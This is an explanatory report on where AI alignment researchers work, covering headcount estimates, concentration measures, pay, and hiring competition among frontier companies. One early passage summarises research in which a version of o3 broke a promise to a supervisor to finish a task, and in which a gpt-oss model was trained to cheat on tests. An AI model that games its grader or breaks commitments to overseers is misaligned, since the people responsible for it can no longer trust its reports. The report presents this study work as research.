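# Where alignment researchers work: talent concentration, researcher mobility and the spread of safety practice

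## Who does alignment research and what it requires

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Few people do it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that all of technical AI safety, a wider field, had about 600 full-time equivalents. Many of these people work for frontier companies, the ones that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest work for nonprofits, government institutes, universities and startups, and all these employers recruit from the same small pool. Besides setting a researcher's salary, an employer largely determines which models the researcher can study, how large an experiment can be, and whether anyone outside can read the results.

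### Alignment, safety and capabilities research

Safety research includes interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs), tests for dangerous abilities, robustness against attack and the prevention of misuse, as well as alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the aim as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which covers work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects and leaves out misuse. Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems more able.

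OpenAI's o3 model has been the subject of both capabilities and alignment research. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. The part of that training meant to improve performance on tasks was capabilities research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) then examined whether the model had, as a side effect, learned to seek high scores from the grader instead of doing what its developers wanted. The research team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

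Ordinary behaviour cannot settle that, because the two look identical whenever the grader rewards the right thing. So the researchers trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the second described one that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task that forced them to choose between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The alignment finding is that, as capabilities training went on, the model's honesty on this task came to depend much more on what it had learned about its grader.

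An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what an attacker could do, for example by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. This is safety research but usually not alignment research, because the danger comes from the user and the model may be doing exactly what that user asks. Bengio and colleagues list uplift studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security, alongside filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data.

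Some projects are hard to classify as either alignment or capabilities research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used its model Claude as an alignment researcher. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it, tested the result and tried again. On deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. Six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%, though they had no chance to test and revise their proposals. The project's purpose is clearly alignment, but agents that can raise a model's honesty score this way can presumably raise its coding score too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many safety researchers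 read, predicts that incentives will lead companies to use safety work to advance capabilities wherever they can. Other companies could also use Anthropic's work this way, because it released the software that runs the agents for anyone to use.

Part of the trouble is that "alignment" has several meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three: AI that reliably does what people ask, AI that does not worsen social harms, and AI that does not pursue undesirable goals of its own and take over. Someone using the first meaning will count a drop in hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as progress on alignment. Someone worried about takeover may object that the same change makes a system more competent without making its goals any safer. This report sorts projects by their main aim, so it counts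 Anthropic's experiment as alignment research and treats any gain in capabilities, however large, as a by-product.

### The five kinds of employer

Alignment research began outside industry. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran a research institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016, according to Jha and colleagues. Also in 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a philosophical concern into a list of engineering problems. Teams grew at DeepMind and OpenAI, and in 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Governments followed in 2023, when the UK launched what is now the AI Security Institute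 at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advertisement describes it as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. The United States announced its own institute at about the same time.

Frontier companies now run several safety teams each. Arb Research lists more than ten at Anthropic, including an interpretability team and one that stress-tests the company's own alignment work. Even so, safety staff make up less than 5% of all staff at each of the five companies Arb compared. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do without human help. Government institutes test models and advise their governments on the risks. University groups do research and train doctoral students, many of whom later work for the other employers. Startups turn safety research into products, such as tools for inspecting the inside of a model or testing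 it before release.

Pay is the easiest thing to compare because employers advertise it. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a safety post open in 2026, pays $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* pays $250,000 to $450,000, and METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. A well-funded nonprofit can therefore match a company's advertised salary but not its equity, since a nonprofit has no shares to give. Smaller nonprofits may not be able to match the salary either.

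The public sector pays much less. One AI Security Institute advertisement offers £65,000 to £145,000. Even at two dollars to the pound, the top of that range would be below the bottom of OpenAI's. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research associate posts at £45,505 to £51,465. These posts resemble postdoctoral jobs at British universities. Startups usually pay partly in shares, which may end up worth a great deal or nothing.

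The employers rank differently on computing power and access to models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that the leading companies hold internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Their staff can work on those systems, subject to internal rules. A government institute can come fairly close to matching this. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and access to leading models before release. It pays far less than OpenAI or METR but offers researchers resources that most nonprofits and universities cannot.

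Nonprofits can study a company's internal models only if the company agrees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring of 2026, but this access was exceptional. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers still decide what access outsiders get, and that it often consists of sending questions through a public interface. Most university groups and startups use the same interfaces or work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

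The order is roughly reversed for freedom to publish. Academics decide what to publish unless a sponsor or partner company has attached conditions. Nonprofits can publish their own work freely but have less freedom with anything a company has shown them in confidence. The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* advertisement offers "opportunities for external publication" rather than a right to publish, and some of the institute's work relates to national security. At startups, freedom to publish depends on whether the result is also the product.

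Frontier companies publish a good deal of safety work. Arb Research lists 21 pieces from Anthropic in 2025, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. But each company decides what to publish, and the international report by Bengio and colleagues notes that developers keep much of what they know to themselves, including how they trained a model and what safety problems arose along the way.

### Why headcount is not enough

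Research capacity consists of researchers and the computing power, model access and freedom to publish that they need for their work. Two researchers with access to a frontier model can do some work that ten researchers without access cannot.

Outside researchers could repeat only part of the o3 study. Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Ten outside researchers with enough computing power could repeat that part of the work, but they could not have shown that the tendency grew while OpenAI was training o3. That requires copies of the model saved at different points in training, which OpenAI holds. Outsiders could likewise repeat only part of Anthropic's experiment. Its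 agents mostly practised on small models, including Gemma-2-2B, which Google lets anyone download. The last test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training, and nobody outside the company could have run it without Anthropic's help.

Alignment research depends on this kind of access more than much other AI research does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) attributes this to a difference in what has to be shown: mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do. A single success proves an ability, but to make a credible case that a behaviour is absent, researchers have to test the model hard and in many ways, which can mean retraining it or using a variant without the usual refusals. They also need to know how the developer trained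 it, and to have weeks instead of days. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) accordingly treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate things, since an outside team can have one without the other two.

Computing power can also substitute for people, up to a point. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call alignment progress "bottlenecked by human researchers" in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project that tried to ease the shortage with AI agents. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than they are. The score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential that a method recovered. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered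 23%. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

Many university groups could afford that sum, but the follow-up suggests that automation won't put them on equal terms with AI companies. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model with Anthropic's own training infrastructure, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. A university group could have found the method but would have had no way to learn that it failed at production scale.

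Publication belongs in the definition because a result that stays inside one company may make that company's models safer, but nobody else can check it or build on it. A researcher who moves from a university to a frontier company can therefore discover more while the rest of the field learns less from their work. Counts of researchers by employer include such moves but don't measure either effect.

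### The two claims about hiring

If employers hold so much of the capacity, how they compete for people matters. Arguments about this competition use four terms from economics and law. Monopsony power is an employer's ability to hold pay below the value workers add, because few other employers hire for their skills. An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. In a no-poach agreement, employers agree not to recruit each other's workers. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and moves mainly with the people who have it.

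Two claims about this labour market need testing. The first is that bidding wars and purchases of whole teams concentrate safety researchers in a few companies. The second is that researchers who change employers spread capabilities more than they spread safety practice.

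## How many safety researchers there are and how concentrated they are

Judging whether bidding wars concentrate safety researchers in a few companies requires knowing how many there are and where they work, and estimates differ widely. The most detailed count places about a seventh of the field at three frontier companies, while a rougher estimate places more than half of one influential part of the field at Anthropic alone. Most of the gap comes from disagreement over who counts as a safety researcher.

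### Measuring concentration

Suppose there are n employers, that employer i has xᵢ researchers, and that X is the total. The top-k share is the part of the total that the k largest employers hold. With the employers in order from largest to smallest:

top-k share = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / X

This is easy to understand, but it depends on the choice of k and ignores how the researchers divide among those k employers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every employer. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

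HHI = (100x₁/X)² + (100x₂/X)² + … + (100xₙ/X)²

Squaring each employer's share gives large employers extra weight. The HHI runs from near 0, when there are many small employers, to 10,000, when one employer has all the researchers. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same value, so an HHI of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal-sized employers.

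The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the employers are in size. It is 0 when all are the same size and approaches 1 when one of many has nearly everyone. With the employers in order from smallest to largest this time:

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (nX) − (n + 1)/n

If four employers have 10, 10, 20 and 60 researchers, the largest has a 60% share, the HHI is 4,200 and the Gini coefficient is 0.40. If each employer splits into two equal halves, the largest share falls to 30% and the HHI to 2,100, but the Gini coefficient stays at 0.40. The Gini coefficient can therefore be high in a market with hundreds of employers, where a researcher has plenty of choice, and zero in a market where two employers each have half the researchers. The top-k share and the HHI are more useful for questions about competition between employers.

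### The 2025 count of the field

The estimate of about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety comes from a list of 70 organisations, 68 of them still active in September 2025, with 620 FTEs between them. Its compiler found the organisations through web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. For the frontier companies, the compiler looked at research agendas and publications and counted only teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability.

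That method produced 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which together make up 85 of the 620, or 14%. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest employer on the list, with 50, and the three largest entries of any kind hold 21%. The HHI is about 330, equivalent to roughly 30 equal-sized employers, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.50. The employers differ a good deal in size, but there are so many that none dominates. If these figures were right, it would be hard to argue that the field is concentrated in a few companies.

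Some errors in the list are clerical. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and the rows add up to slightly more than the stated total. Neither error matters much. Removing either Apart entry, or merging the two, changes the HHI by at most about 20 points and leaves the three companies' share between 13% and 15%.

The company figures are a bigger problem. Arb Research found more than ten safety teams at Anthropic, which would mean fewer than four people per team if the company had only 40 safety researchers. The compiler accepted that the company numbers could be too low, partly because many staff work on safety some of the time. Estimating a team's size from its publications can also easily miss people whose safety work stays internal, because companies choose what to publish, and the location of these people matters most to a claim about companies.

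Universities probably have the same problem on a larger scale. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the list really measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". An academic who studies the robustness of language models may work only on safety but not belong to any organisation with safety in its name. The list does include the Berkeley center, but gives it 10 FTEs, where the researcher who objected would have estimated 18. The list also has only one Chinese research group, at Peking University, although others in China describe their work as AI safety.

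The list also overcounts somewhat, since not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research. For example, it includes 20 FTEs at MATS, a fellowship programme whose own staff mainly train and support other researchers. In a companion list of non-technical organisations, someone at a Cambridge research centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on questions relevant to advanced AI. The Berkeley researcher still expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right for the technical list.

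The same compiler had estimated 300 technical FTEs in 2022, so the field appears to have doubled in three years. A curve fitted to the newer list gives growth of 21% a year, which would put the total at about 750 in 2026. But the published list gives only one FTE figure for each organisation, and the curve seems to apply it to every year since the organisation began. If so, the curve mostly tracks the founding of new organisations and misses hiring by existing ones. The claim about bidding wars depends on the companies' share having risen, which the list can't show without past figures.

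Employers also grow at different rates. The AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff, twice the number on the list. Correcting only that entry would add 50 people outside the companies and lower the companies' share to 13%, so a fair update would have to revise the figures for every large employer at once.

### Safety staff inside the companies

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" of AI companies' staffing and concluded that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's online summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. That is about 3.4% of the workforce, consistent with Arb Research's finding that safety staff were below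 5% at each company it compared.

The 3.4% measures how a company divides its staff, which has no direct bearing on how concentrated safety researchers are. Four companies could employ every safety researcher in the world and still have 97% of their staff working on something else. The 373 is the relevant figure for concentration, and it is more than four times the 85 on the 2025 list.

According to Mentat, the column also did not disclose how Olson counted or defined safety roles, and the total includes roughly 200 people at OpenAI but only two or three at xAI. That would give OpenAI more than half of the four companies' safety staff. On the 2025 list, OpenAI has the smallest safety staff of the three companies, with fewer than half as many people as Anthropic. The two counts therefore disagree about both the number of safety staff and which company has the most.

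Using the second count for the three companies raises their share of the 2025 list from 14% to 41%. The list has 535 FTEs without them, and adding the 373 from the second count makes 908. The original list does not include xAI, but its two or three people make almost no difference.

The new HHI depends on how the 373 are divided among the companies. If OpenAI has 200 and xAI has three, about 170 remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The HHI is about 780 if those two have equal numbers and about 960 if one has nearly all of the 170.

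| | 2025 list | 2025 list with Olson's company figure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers in total | 620 | 908 |
| At the frontier companies | 85 | 373 |
| Frontier companies' share | 14% | 41% |
| HHI | about 330 | about 780 to 960 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized employers | about 30 | 10 to 13 |

The 41% is not a corrected figure, because the second column of numbers mixes two counts that define safety work differently. The list is meant to cover technical research only. The 373 may include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their flaws, people who enforce rules on users, and policy staff, and only some of these jobs are technical safety research.

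If only half of the 373 did the kind of research that the list covers, the companies' share would be 26%. It would also be 26% if all 373 counted but there were twice as many researchers outside the companies. The doubling has some support, since the Berkeley group's own estimate was nearly twice the list's. With both adjustments, the share falls to 15%, almost exactly the original figure, but for a field of more than 1,200 people.

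The companies would need about 535 safety researchers to hold half of the field, if the numbers elsewhere stayed as listed. The March figure may understate how close they are. Mentat notes a report, published three days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total headcount during 2026. If its safety staff grew in proportion, the four companies would have about 570 safety researchers, more than half of the field. But its safety staff may not grow in proportion, and the rest of the field has been hiring too.

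### Counting experience as well as people

A headcount gives a recent graduate the same weight as the leader of a research team. One participant in an online debate tried to adjust for this and estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has supplied much of the safety field's staff. The estimate came from private spreadsheets that the participant had discussed with other people. An unweighted count of full-time staff at safety organisations gave Anthropic an even larger share, which the participant thought was too high.

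The 55% can't be checked without the spreadsheets, but weighting alone can't plausibly explain it. Anthropic has 40 of the 620 FTEs on the 2025 list, or 6%, so each of its researchers would have to count for as much as 18 researchers elsewhere to reach 55%. Even if Anthropic had all of the roughly 170 people who remain in the Bloomberg figure after OpenAI and xAI, the ratio would have to be about five to one. The restriction to effective altruism probably explains much of the gap, because it leaves out most university groups and many startups. The 55% covers only people in that community, so it shouldn't be quoted as Anthropic's share of the whole field.

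Still, Anthropic appears to have many more people with prior safety experience than METR, although the 2025 list gives the two employers similar headcounts (40 and 31 FTEs). In a separate exchange, someone who hires for METR named, from memory, 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on safety before they joined, and expected to be wrong about two or so. Of the 30, 21 had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had come from full-time safety work in universities or nonprofits. The same person estimated that only two or three of METR's current staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before they arrived.

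Others in the exchange disputed this. One replied that about half of METR's staff had been around the safety field for four to eight years, as students, interns, grantmakers or researchers, and would probably be doing related work elsewhere if METR did not exist. The disagreement is about what counts as experience. If only years in full-time technical safety jobs count, experience looks more concentrated in the companies that have offered such jobs the longest than it does if other involvement in the field also counts.

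Weighting matters more as the number of newcomers grows. A spring 2026 estimate put the number of people completing technical safety fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, several times the number of FTEs on the 2025 list. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. If the other programmes matched that rate, one year's fellows would more than double the field, which suggests that many do not find safety jobs or that some complete more than one programme. Employers report a shortage of senior researchers who can work independently and supervise newcomers. An employer with a modest share of all safety researchers could therefore have a large share of the senior ones.

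### What happened among AI workers in general

None of these counts follows the same employers over time. There is better evidence on change for AI workers in general, most of whom don't work on safety. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between publicly listed firms from 2010 to 2022. It treats a job as AI-related if its title or description contains at least one of 213 terms, and counts a move as an AI move if the worker is leaving such a job. It analyzes the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia separately and leaves out moves between them.

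The study measures inflows, meaning the number of workers who join each firm from other firms in a given year. The top tenth of firms received 55.8% of AI inflows in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022, while the Gini coefficient rose from 0.602 to 0.785. The concentration of other workers' inflows hardly changed, with the top tenth receiving about 83% and the Gini coefficient staying at about 0.885. AI hiring became much more concentrated but was still less concentrated than other hiring in 2022.

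Part of the rise may simply reflect the growing number of AI moves. The calculation leaves out firms that received nobody. When moves were rare, many of the remaining firms would have received only one or two people each, so the distribution could not be very unequal. As hiring grows, large firms can receive many more people than small ones even if competition hasn't changed. It is hard to say how much of the increase this explains, but the figures for other workers, who moved in far greater numbers, stayed steady, as one would expect if volume played some part.

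Li and colleagues also tested whether firms that had already hired many AI workers found it easier to hire more. They assumed that a firm attracts new hires at a rate proportional to k^α, where k is the number of hires it has already made. If α is 1, a firm with ten times as many past hires attracts new ones ten times as fast. If α is above 1, it attracts them more than ten times as fast, and an early lead tends to grow.

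For AI workers the exponent was 1.046 in the United States, 1.035 in Europe and 1.239 in Southeast Asia. For other workers it was between 0.960 and 0.972. In the United States, a firm with ten times the past AI hires would attract new ones about 11 times as fast, compared with about nine times for other workers. The difference is small in any one year but can build up. In Southeast Asia the same firm would hire AI workers about 17 times as fast. It is unclear from the exponent why large recruiters do better. Past hires may attract new ones, but a firm with higher pay, more computing power or a better reputation would also keep hiring more, regardless of who had joined before.

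However, the leading firms changed more often in AI than in other labour markets. The researchers scored each firm with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, which gives a firm a high score if it attracts workers from other high-scoring firms. They called the top tenth in each market the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of firms in the AI core were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other labour. The figures were 66.9% and 91.0% in Europe, and 32.0% and 79.8% in Southeast Asia. Firms outside the core were also more likely to enter it in AI than in other labour markets. In the United States, 3.6% entered the AI core each year, compared with 1.1% for other labour.

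Some of that turnover is probably noise. The AI networks are much smaller, so a few moves can push a firm above or below the cutoff, which may be why retention was so low in Southeast Asia. Membership of the top tenth is also a poor guide to the very top, where Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the American ranking in 2022. New firms could enter the core while the same few giants kept taking the largest share of the workers.

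Li and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in a firm's PageRank score was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly, what it would cost to buy the firm and take on its debts) the following year, after allowing for the size of its workforce and its assets. They also compared firms that had climbed the ranking sharply with similar firms that had not, and found that the climbers were worth about 10% more in later years. The link with earnings was less clear. These results do not show that hiring raised the firms' value because, as the researchers acknowledge, good prospects may attract both investors and AI workers.

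### How far the findings apply to safety researchers

The dataset covers only listed firms, so it contains very few of the employers that matter for safety. It excludes universities, nonprofits and government institutes, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were unlisted throughout the period. Google DeepMind appears only as part of Alphabet. A researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2021 would not be recorded as a move, nor would one who went from a doctorate to Google. The keywords do not separate safety from capabilities work, and the data stop in 2022, before most of the recent competition for AI researchers.

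The 73.0% is a share of one year's moves between listed firms, while the 14% and the 41% are shares of the people employed, so it cannot substitute for the missing figure on safety. An employer can take most of the new hires each year and still hold a stable share of the workforce if it also loses people quickly. The study shows that hiring can become more concentrated while the leading recruiters change, and the safety field has already seen one such change. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by 2025 it had more safety researchers than either OpenAI or Google DeepMind, at least on the 2025 list.

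The safety field is also far smaller than the labour market in the study, so its figures can change abruptly. If one group of 20 researchers moved from a nonprofit to a frontier company, the companies' share on the 2025 list would rise from 14% to 17%. A similar move between two listed firms would hardly change the figures for a market with thousands of employers.

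## How bidding for researchers works

AI companies want to add experienced researchers much faster than anyone can train them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022. OpenAI's headcount in these jobs has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, though both started small. A company can't keep doubling its research staff by training beginners, and few technology employers are trying to. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) found that entry-level hiring was about 65% below its 2019 level at 12 large technology companies and about 76% below it at early-stage startups.

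A company that needs experienced researchers within a year has to hire them away from other employers. It makes an offer, the current employer may make a counter-offer, and both offers usually include shares that the researcher receives over several years. The researcher weighs the money against the work, the colleagues and each employer's purpose.

### Why computing power raises pay

A company can profitably bid up to the value that one more researcher would add to its output, and computing power raises that value. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A researcher whose idea cut that need by 0.1% would save Anthropic $800 million. The same idea would save $1,000 at a university with a computing budget of $1 million.

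A standard production function from economics makes the link explicit:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is the value of the research output, K is computing power and L is the number of researchers. A measures how productively the employer combines the two, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on computing power. Differentiating with respect to L gives the value of one more researcher:

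∂Y/∂L = (1−a)·Y/L = (1−a)·A·(K/L)^a

In a competitive market, pay tends towards this value, because an employer that offers less will lose the researcher to one that offers more. The value rises with K/L, the computing power per researcher. If a is 0.5, increasing this ratio tenfold makes one more researcher worth 10^0.5 times as much, or about 3.2 times. At the same a, if a company doubles its researchers without buying more computing power, the value of the next one falls by about 29%.

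The model also predicts that if two employers are equally productive and researchers care only about pay, researchers will move to the better payer until pay is equal. Pay is equal when both employers have the same computing power per researcher, so an employer with 90% of the computing power would end up with 90% of the researchers.

This model simplifies real hiring. It treats researchers as interchangeable, so it can explain high average pay but not why one person is offered a hundred times a colleague's salary. It assumes that employers compete for researchers, but an employer with monopsony power can pay researchers less than the value they add. It also assumes that computing power always makes researchers more valuable, but Claude agents already do some research themselves and could eventually lower the demand for people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that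 some researchers expect this and want to use their bargaining power while they have it.

The value of a is a guess too. In the model, a share 1−a of the output goes to researchers and the rest to computing power, so a value of 0.5 implies equal spending on both. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts Anthropic's employee compensation at $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $6.8 billion a year. If Anthropic spread its computing commitments over ten years, computing would cost about 12 times as much as staff. That would imply an a of about 0.92, and ten times the computing power would then make a researcher more than eight times as valuable. But much of that computing power serves customers and many employees aren't researchers, so 0.92 is no better an estimate for research than 0.5.

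The model fits safety research least well because Y is hard to define there. A cheaper way to train an AI model visibly lowers the company's costs, but a test that catches a model deceiving its users may prevent an expensive incident or may only delay a release. Safety researchers need computing power, but it raises their pay only to the extent that the employer values their findings. Bidding should therefore be most intense for capabilities researchers.

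### Offers, counter-offers and shares

By mid-2025 some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). The company was also trying to stop staff from joining Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its counter-offers reportedly included retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more.

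Shares make offers hard to compare. They usually vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in instalments, often over four years, and loses any that haven't vested by leaving early. A researcher who receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and leaves after one, gives up $3 million at the original price, or $9 million if the price has tripled. A rival has to make up most of that loss before its offer becomes attractive. A company with a fast-rising share price can therefore keep people without making counter-offers.

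The prospect of a stock market listing also attracts researchers, because employees can sell their shares more easily once a company is listed. Fortune (2026) made this point in June, when Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all preparing to list. Axios reports that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies listed.

Some employers refuse to match outside offers. OODA Loop reports that when Meta approached Anthropic's staff in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said matching would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not targeted. Matching would also have given those engineers a reason to seek outside offers.

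Researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach, according to Axios. Google DeepMind lost some of its appeal to researchers who wanted that freedom. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had toughened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some sensitive ones. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that hiring and retention had worsened over the same period. Rivals were also raising their offers, so the timing doesn't show how much the publication rules mattered. One former engineer complained more broadly that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google".

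Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares for staff other than the founders. These shares carry votes on limited matters but have no economic value.

### The bidding of 2025 and 2026

Meta started the most expensive round of bidding in the summer of 2025, when it was staffing a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself. The best-known offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had spent 11 years at Meta before joining OpenAI and then co-founding the startup Thinking Machines Lab. It could have been worth $1.5 billion, assuming the largest possible bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

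Tulloch turned down the offer, joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had already delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models. Kabir writes of a researcher who left Meta after a year, having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If that researcher is Tulloch, the figure comes from the offer he refused.

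Several of Meta's other prized recruits also left soon after arriving, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. OpenAI has also had recruits leave quickly. News that the theoretical physicist Xi Yin was joining came out in late May 2026, and Yin announced a departure on 3 November, according to 凤凰网's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026).

In June 2026 Google lost two of its most prominent researchers within about a day. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of today's language models and co-led work on Gemini, left for OpenAI. Google had brought Shazeer back less than two years earlier in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

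Both new employers were preparing to go public. Anthropic (2026) had announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June, less than three weeks before Jumper's move, and OpenAI had also filed confidentially. The timing is consistent with researchers wanting shares before the companies went public, but Anthropic had been attracting DeepMind's staff well before it filed.

Some researchers left to start companies instead. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three senior colleagues founded the startup Discovery Loop. ChinaTechNews reported in *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's leading internet companies within a year, and that top pay reached about $2.8 million. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model-building unit, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Others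 who left the large companies founded startups or moved to traditional industries.

### Pay for safety posts

None of these people is known mainly for safety research, and advertised pay for safety posts is far lower. The OpenAI and METR posts described earlier offer salaries of up to about $450,000, and the AI Security Institute pays much less.

Shares widen the pay gap between companies and other employers. Kabir puts Anthropic's average compensation cost at $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. If Anthropic's safety researchers cost the average amount, METR's highest advertised salary is about a third of that, and the AI Security Institute's is less than a quarter, even at two dollars to the pound. But the average covers all staff, and a few very large awards could pull it well above what a typical safety researcher gets. An accounting cost is also not the same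 as the money an employee receives.

A nonprofit that wanted to compete on total pay would probably have to replace the shares that AI companies offer with cash, which would make each researcher far more expensive than METR's published salaries suggest. Governments are even less able to do this. The AI Security Institute has still built a large technical staff, so a good number of people will accept much lower pay for its access, its purpose or a job in London.

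### Which companies gain and lose staff

SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees stayed at each company for two years. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The 2026 edition updates neither measure, but Zeki's figures are more recent.

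| | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki, in Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
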